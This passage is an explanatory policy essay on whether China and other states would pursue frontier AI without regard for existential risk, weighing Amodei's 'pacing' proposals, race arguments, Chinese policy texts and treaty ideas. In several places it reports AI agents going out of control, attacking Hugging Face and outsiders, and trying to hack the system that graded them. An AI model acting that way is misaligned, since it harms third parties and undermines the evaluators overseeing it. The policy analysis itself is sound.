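# Would China and other states pursue frontier AI without regard for existential risk, and what does that mean for Western restraint?

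## The argument and what it assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the strongest of them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. People who want American developers to slow down are usually told that if America stops, China will not. Critics made this argument repeatedly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

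Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Amodei (2026) takes a milder form of the same view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That wording covers Russia or a Gulf monarchy as well as China.

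CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half gave competition with China that rating. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, said she could not accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

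An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage, so it includes every existential risk as well as disasters from which humanity could recover, such as an AI-assisted pathogen that kills millions of people. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. It could in principle do damage on either scale.

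Writers do not keep to these definitions. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) cite Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor who counts AI-built weapons of mass destruction among the "existential risks". Under the definitions above, most such cases would be only catastrophic.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them.

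### Four claims inside the objection

"If we stop, China will not" sounds like a single prediction. As an argument against restraint it needs more than that:

1. Rivals are indifferent to catastrophic risk.
2. Rivals are able to reach the frontier.
3. Western restraint would not change what rivals do.
4. A rival arriving first would be worse than the West arriving first through haste.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A government may care nothing about the risk but lack the chips, money or talent to reach the frontier, so its indifference puts a cautious West at very little disadvantage. It may also have other goals for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual task a person can (Chan's testimony,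 2026). Many people in Washington doubt this. Whether or not he is right, the objection holds only if a state has both the ability and the intention to reach the frontier.

A government can also take the risk seriously but keep developing frontier AI because it distrusts whoever is asking it to stop. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Beijing's public reaction to the September calls fits his description. A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported for the state-run Global Times that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to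 contain China. These reactions suggest that American restraint might not lead China to hold back even if Beijing is worried about the danger, but they do not show that Beijing is indifferent to it.

Rivals might also slow down without caring about existential risk, a possibility that public debate mostly overlooks. Chinese developers gain a good deal from following close behind American ones. They train models on the outputs of stronger ones to copy some of their abilities (a technique called distillation), buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and adopt techniques that others have already proved. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of these advantages. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* rejects what it calls a common intuition, that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead.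 The estimates behind that conclusion rest on thin data, but the mechanism does not depend on attitudes in Beijing.

The fourth claim is a comparison, and people often defend only one half of it. In his first essay, as quoted by TechRadar, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this warning "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. If a hurried system escapes its makers' control, their nationality matters much less. Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the objection for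 this reason.

Indifference to the risk therefore matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests. It supports the claim about how states would act, since a government that sees no danger has no reason of its own to slow down. But a government that does see the danger could still press ahead out of distrust, and dependence on American models could slow a rival even if it is indifferent.

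The objection that China would continue if America stopped alone also doesn't apply to a mutual pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Against that proposal, the objector has to argue that China would refuse the treaty or break it, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

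In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz presses Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that careful developers can build it safely, would apply even if China took part.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) treats how China would act as an open question. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, would first pause AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

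### Kinds of restraint

How much a rival gains depends on what the cautious side gives up, and "slowing down" can mean at least four different things.

A developer can train as before but limit release by delaying the launch, admitting only selected customers or keeping the weights private. ChinaTalk does not count this as slowing AI, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Outsiders, including rivals who want to copy the model, lose access for a while.

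How much a pause in training achieves depends on what else stops. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to one large training run while other research continued, and estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The pause he favours is a halt to all AI research and development, a much larger measure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that a developer keeps training but spends time on safety, so that testing and safeguards catch up with each new model. He says explicitly that this does not involve a halt to training. He has since proposed, as one tool, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future ones. Lifland estimates from modelling, with wide uncertainty, that such a rule would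 delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

A developer can also decline to build a class of system at all, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Lifland thinks nobody should build existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to do it safely. Even Amodei, who opposes a pause, thinks no company should let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes the waiting period as a way to keep to that limit, so the categories overlap in practice.

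Each kind can be unilateral, with no matching commitment from rivals, or reciprocal, where each side holds back only if the other does. Amodei's plan moves from unilateral towards reciprocal restraint. Anthropic first admits outside evaluators on its own, then companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally governments try to bring in authoritarian states.

As Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves in the middle stage. A lead here is how long a rival takes to match the capability of a country's best models. Amodei supports protecting it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

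### Degrees of regard for risk

"Without regard for existential risk" could describe governments that have little in common. A scale of four steps keeps them apart:

- Unaware: leaders and their advisers do not know the arguments about the danger.
- Aware but unconcerned: they know the arguments and consider the danger remote or speculative.
- Concerned but unwilling to pay: they think the danger is real and will fund research or publish guidance, as long as development does not slow.
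- Willing to pay if others do: they would accept delays, limits or inspections on condition that their rivals accepted them too.

The differences matter for policy because evidence of the risk might persuade a government that is unaware or unconcerned, but would do little for one that is already worried and fears falling behind. A government at the last step mainly needs a way to check that others are keeping to the agreement.

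Governments are hard to place on the scale. Four people who attended talks in Geneva in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Taken at face value, that puts China at the second step, aware but unconcerned. Sullivan more or less accepts this reading, because he thinks Chinese officials were much less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese side was as ignorant of the risks or as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. A delegation that expects a trap has reason to play down its concern, so what it says in negotiations is weak evidence either way.

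Domestic policy documents point somewhat higher up the scale, close to the third step. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer had described detailed official Chinese guidance on loss of control, though they judged that China still weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

American statements belong on the same scale. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". He sounded aware of the risk but unconcerned, although he conceded a need for some regulation. According to AP, Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", provided the country did not lose its edge, so he was concerned but unwilling to give up that edge for safety. An official in Beijing who read only these remarks could make the same "if we stop" argument about the United States.

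### How to weigh a Chinese text

Much of the evidence about Chinese attitudes consists of documents that differ in political authority, and quoting one without saying how authoritative it is can badly mislead readers. The table lists the documents roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, speeches by Xi Jinping | The top leadership | National priorities |
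| Plenum decisions | The Party's Central Committee | The direction that ministries must follow |
| Laws and administrative regulations | The legislature; the State Council, China's cabinet | Binding duties |
| Departmental rules | The CAC and other ministries | Binding duties of lower legal rank |
| Frameworks and most technical standards | TC260 and similar committees | Expected practice and possible future rules |
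| Think-tank papers | CAICT and others | Ideas in circulation among advisers |
| Commentary | Scholars, state-run newspapers | How informed people read policy |

A Party document's political authority is separate from its legal force. Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* describes the Congress report, which Xi delivers on the Central Committee's behalf, as arguably the most important Party document. Decisions made at plenums, the committee's full meetings, can also be very broad. The CCP Central Committee's *Decision of the Fourth Plenum of the 19th Central Committee* (2019), for example, dealt with modernising China's whole system of government. But the legal hierarchy set out in China Justice Observer runs from the constitution down to departmental and local rules, with no level for Party documents.

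A line in a speech by Xi is strong evidence that the Chinese leadership regards a subject as important, but weak evidence that any company must act on it. A binding rule that delays a product is better evidence that the state will make sacrifices to address the subject, even when a much lower office wrote the rule.

Three Chinese bodies come up often. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main AI regulator. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes most of China's AI safety standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry.

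A source's rank is only a starting point for judging how much weight to give it. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer take it seriously because the previous version led to standards. They also consider its intended audience. The official English translation suggests that it was written for foreign readers as diplomacy, but TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it mainly addresses Chinese ministries and developers, which makes it better evidence of what policymakers think. A spokesman's answer to foreign reporters is weaker evidence because it is meant for a foreign audience. Hong's comments on the framework are useful as one influential scholar's reading, but they do not commit the government.

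Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it includes the Party's political security. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and some Western researchers saw a growing consensus on catastrophic risk. China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, compared the pledge with a CAC standard that ten of the signatories had helped to write. The standard lists 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability. Sample test questions include Taiwan's democratisation as one such threat.

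A Chinese promise of "safe" AI may therefore concern censorship, runaway systems or both, and a reader has to look for the specific danger the text describes. Framework 2.0 calls for humans to keep final decision-making authority and for "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. Those passages clearly concern loss of control (shikong, 失控), not content control.

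## The case that rivals will press on, so the West should keep its lead

Some people who expect China to pursue frontier AI regardless of existential risk oppose any slowdown. Others want American developers to slow down, but only as much as their lead allows, so they also want to widen that lead. Both groups repeat arguments that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

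Aschenbrenner wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* and went on to run an investment fund focused on AI. His essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with the claim that superintelligence would decide wars, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

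He then argues that China could compete. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as at best as good as those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could build power plants faster than the United States, and could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. He expected a full Chinese effort once the Communist Party took AGI seriously, though he presented this as an assumption to plan around.

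He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". A government that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also see that it might never catch up if it fell a few months behind. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With superintelligence, a secret crash programme could give the cheating state a decisive advantage.

He concludes that democracies need a lead of about two years, partly for safety. With only two months, nobody would dare to stop and check a dangerous system, whereas a two-year lead would let the leader "cash in" some of its advantage, for example by delaying for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread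 of the technology.

Aschenbrenner allows for slowing down, but only with a secure lead. American officials have mostly argued for keeping the lead and said much less about using it for safety.

### The Trump administration's case against slowing

In May 2025 the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. He said he did not know, because China might not do the same. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In September 2026 Trump said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

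Officials rarely set out the argument in full. Its strongest form is roughly that the gains from leading are enormous, the dangers are remote, and companies already have good reasons to avoid building systems that misbehave. If all this is true, a slowdown would give up large gains for little added safety.

The last of these premises comes from David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. He says the leading companies need no permission to slow down and that legal liability already makes them pay for misbehaving AI. The policy writer Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders when they went out of control in the summer of 2026. Customers have little reason to punish a company for harm to someone else. Courts can award damages to outsiders, but only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

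The administration has also protected the lead less consistently than its language suggests. It has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and has avoided tougher action against chip smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. One reason is that China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has also lobbied for chip sales, arguing that they spread American technology abroad. Officials who believed that only the lead mattered would probably accept a worse trade war to keep those chips out of China.

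Technology companies used the race with China as an argument years before Aschenbrenner wrote. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Transformer accepts that some people making this argument sincerely believe it, but others were seeking government contracts or lighter regulation.

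### Why a Chinese lead might be worse

People who make this case would want the United States to develop frontier AI first even if China were equally careful and the risk of losing control were the same either way. Their reason is what each government might do with a system it controlled.

Advocates of keeping the lead worry about repression inside China. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner argues that obedient robots, constant surveillance and reliable lie detection would remove that check and could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he does not know which values are right, so he wants societies to remain able to find and correct their mistakes. He distrusts the Chinese Communist Party, citing its detention of about a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong.

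They also worry that a government with a decisive military advantage could coerce other countries with threats alone. In a July 2026 letter, Amodei warned that American chips could help the Chinese Communist Party or other governments gain permanent military superiority or repress their own citizens with extreme severity (*Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China*, 2026).

Much of this reasoning applies to America too. If robots could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, they could do so for an American president. Aschenbrenner trusts the US constitution to prevent abuse, but also says that whoever has superintelligence would find its power hard to resist. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, expresses a similar fear about Anthropic. Liu thinks if Anthropic controlled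 the best AI forever, a tiny minority might have access to it while everyone else made do with feeble systems. The argument from political values is therefore a better case for keeping AI under effective checks than for letting any one country dominate.

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide how much danger to risk in order to stay ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying lowers the chance of China winning the race by ten percentage points and raises the chance of losing control of AI by two. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if losing control would be less than five times as bad as a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction would therefore hurry, but someone who expects people to recover from a dictatorship eventually probably would not.

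### McGuire's maximum pressure

Chris McGuire worked on US-China AI policy in the Biden White House and, before that, on arms control with Russia at the State Department. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, May 2026), he agrees that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and that this will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind, citing its conduct at the Geneva talks and its record on arms control. In his view, China will not accept and keep meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

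He sees three ways to change that:

1. Loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises.
2. Apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls, so that the American lead grows.
3. Keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

McGuire rejects the first option because it relies on Chinese goodwill and the third because it relies on a disaster. He expects maximum pressure to make Beijing so afraid of American AI that it would see even modest limits on it as a good deal. China would have little leverage in the talks, but it would be more likely to comply because it would expect stronger American models to detect cheating and help punish it. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks talks could continue in the meantime, provided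 they covered safety and not export controls.

This plan requires the United States to accept limits on its own AI just when it is furthest ahead, and McGuire does not explain why it would. His nuclear example also fits the plan poorly. He says talks with Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the missile crisis, yet the United States had far more nuclear weapons then. The first agreement to cap missile numbers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Shared fear and rough equality seem to have helped more than American superiority did. McGuire could answer that a large lead would be more decisive in AI, because a country can deter a nuclear attack with the few weapons that would survive it, while a country with weaker AI might have no comparable deterrent.

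### Amodei's paced frontier

In January 2026 Amodei said at Davos that AI companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he thought they had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for his proposal, neither of which concerns a change in China.

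Amodei points to two developments. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

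He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems behave as intended.

In the first of his three steps, outside evaluators such as the testing organisation METR would have continuous access, as employees do. They would check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sinha points out that regulators employ those supervisors, whereas an AI company would contract its own evaluators and keep limited power to redact their reports.

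In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, under an exemption from competition law. The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments, for which Sinha describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet missile talks. Satellites could count missiles, but Sinha notes that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' everyday questions.

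Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", because until China joins a slowdown they can slow down only as far as that lead allows. He wants Washington to restrict China's access to chips and to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. In his July letter he argued that China makes too few chips to overtake America without American ones, though distillation partly makes up for the shortage. Aschenbrenner had expected power and construction to matter more than chips for the largest data centres.

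The American lead is too short to provide the full one or two years that Amodei wants in his essay. McGuire puts it at eight months and ChinaTalk at six or seven. To gain the rest without falling behind, the United States would need a larger lead, an agreement with China, or slower Chinese progress. ChinaTalk considers slower progress partly realistic, since it estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so closely.

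McGuire and Amodei also want the lead for different purposes. McGuire wants to bargain with it, while Amodei wants to use it up by taking extra time for safety. A country that has used its lead for testing has less left to bargain with.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from much of what he asks for. It competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Limits on chips and distillation would weaken those competitors while Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) also made the case to a Senate committee, saying that American military and economic leadership might depend on winning at the frontier.

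However, Amodei took this position on chips long before September, calling the controls "existentially important" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025. A binding slowdown would also have some downside for Anthropic. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims about chips against independent estimates, but it does not show that he is wrong.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

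McGuire and Amodei both assume that the United States would eventually give up some of its lead for safety. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models consistently behind for a year, yet people kept describing China as catching up. When benchmarks did not support their fear, they pointed to China's electricity or engineering graduates. Qian argues that these matter little for a temporary slowdown because, for example, more electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips. On this view, the US would always have a reason to get further ahead before slowing down.

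Qian's evidence is mostly about what people say, and nobody has yet seen how Washington would behave with a two-year lead. But Trump already treats the American lead as something to protect. That lead also belongs to several competing companies, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google might move ahead of it, and the American lead over China would hardly change. In his response to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence encourages others to race.

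Aschenbrenner answers that a lead at least makes slowing down possible, whereas in a close race nobody could risk it. Amodei made a similar argument when ChinaTalk asked him how he could fear a race and also support export controls. He replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about two equally matched countries. He later argued that two equal AI powers would be less stable than two nuclear ones, since each might think it could win, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*. In his second essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

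These replies show why a lead could be useful for safety, but they don't show that anyone would use it that way. The best answer to Qian is probably the legislation that Amodei proposed in November, which includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A law could set in advance when companies must slow down. Without one, each company and each president would have to decide that the lead was large enough, and Qian's prediction seems more likely to come true.

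### Could pressure create the hostility it assumes?

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. Officials and state media would probably have attacked any plan that included export controls, so these reactions are weak evidence about how Beijing would act.

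Liu's blog post is more informative about the pressure on Chinese developers, because he was writing for Chinese readers about his own work. He expects AI to take over his speciality within a year, but he keeps helping to build it because other companies would develop the same models anyway. American developers give the same reason. That reason would apply even without American export controls, so his post does not show that the controls caused the race.

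Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, have modelled a race between a leader and a follower, and Sinha applies their results to Amodei's plan. The outcome depends on:

- the gap between the two sides,
- the advantage to the winner,
- the cost of losing control, and
- how sure the players are that there is a prize at all.

Under some conditions both sides pause, and under others both race. Both may also prefer to pause but don't because each fears the other would cheat. In a fourth outcome, which is the one Amodei fears, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

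In Sinha's model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. An agreement also becomes harder to justify as the winner's advantage grows, so statements such as "whoever wins AI wins" could make agreement less likely if Beijing believed them. This is only a model, but it suggests that evidence about the danger might do more to slow China than tighter chip controls would.

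Some critics object mainly to the way Amodei talks about China. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that export controls may be sound but thinks calling China a "grave danger" leaves little room for talks. Mowshowitz supports the controls but dislikes the "aggressively adversarial framing" of an earlier Amodei essay. Softer language would do no harm, but Beijing also objects to the controls themselves.

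Pressure on China would be most dangerous if it worked. Aschenbrenner expects a country that is about to fall permanently behind to consider sabotaging or attacking its rival's data centres while it still can. He would offer China a deal partly to prevent this. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat to its security, but an attack would be most tempting when Beijing sees it that way. The United States would then have to convince China that accepting defeat was safe, even though the United States might soon be able to destroy China's nuclear forces.

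McGuire would reply that China was already uncooperative at the Geneva talks. But the United States had imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, well before those talks, so the talks cannot show how China would behave without pressure. In September 2026, after Washington had relaxed some of its chip controls, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline suggests that some cooperation is possible without maximum pressure, but it does not limit what either country can build, and McGuire thinks China will refuse such limits.

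## The case for Western restraint despite rivals

Supporters of Western restraint make three easily confused arguments, not all of which assume that China is cautious or would follow a Western example. Someone who accepts one may have good reason to reject another. Some supporters think that talk of a race helps to create one, so China might match Western restraint. Others think no country can win by building a superintelligence it cannot control. A third group expects any country that tries to dominate through AI to provoke its rivals into sabotage or attack.

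### Does talk of a race create one?

University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. The paper, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), contrasts the rhetoric about the race with the reality.

Countries can start an AI race by believing they are already in one. If American officials say that the first country with superintelligence will rule the rest, Chinese officials may decide that they must not come second, and so spend more on frontier models and less time testing them. American officials may then treat the Chinese effort as proof that the race was real all along.

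Two Chinese scholars, neither of whom speaks for the government, make a related case. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, set out hers in an essay on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her argument that the race narrative hides how interconnected AI development is, gives developers the wrong incentives on safety and deepens mistrust. She also fears that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University adds that the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

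ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* collects comments from several China specialists, two of whom give examples of China reacting to America. One says that after Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find security flaws, people in China worried about the country's cyber defences and felt a new urgency to build comparable offensive tools. Another says that Chinese developers began chasing coding ability once Anthropic had identified it as the key to AI that improves itself. However, the Chinese were reacting mainly to what Mythos could do, so gentler language from Washington would not have prevented their response.

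Critics think this argument is too hopeful about Beijing. Like McGuire, they distrust China because of its record in arms control, and they expect it to use AI talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. The ChinaFile contributor who reports this view accepts that the critics may be right, but replies that China has paid more attention to AI risk as models have improved. In late 2024, China also joined the United States in a statement that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. China probably gave up little by joining that statement, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its best models.

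A better reply is that Xiao's proposals require very little trust. According to the same newsletter's summary, she calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI accidents, and a channel for reporting incidents. Cai wants such exchanges to be reciprocal and says China would not accept rules written by the United States alone. Rivals have done similar work before, as when Washington and Moscow together developed ways to verify arms control during the Cold War (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*).

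None of these steps would slow AI development, though. They could reduce mistrust with little sacrifice, but they give no strong reason to expect China to match an expensive pause. Financial incentives now help sustain the race, even if rhetoric helped start it. Roughly 40% of the American stock market's value depends on the AI boom, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and investors would still want their returns if politicians stopped talking about winning.

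### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They said companies and countries might then need to buy time, but that each is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those technical and political tools (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

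Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

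The letter does not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. Some go further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

The signatories believe the race is real, since they describe the pressure as intense and say they cannot resist it alone. Their letter is good evidence that many people building frontier AI would welcome a slowdown that bound everyone. But press reports mention signatories only from American-owned companies, so the letter isn't evidence of whether Chinese developers would too.

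Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone loses. If that is right, each side has a reason to break any agreement it makes.

### Why there may be no winner

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a superintelligence built by either the United States or China would kill people in both countries, so neither could protect itself by building one first. A country with a reckless rival would then have reason to stop the rival, but not to build a superintelligence itself.

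Yet MIRI's governance researchers do not conclude that America should simply stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it on the rest of the world. Many others in this camp also want a rule that applies to everyone. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports building it.

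Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades, while people go on using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and bring in other countries. The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations a model requires, measured in FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
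- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring.
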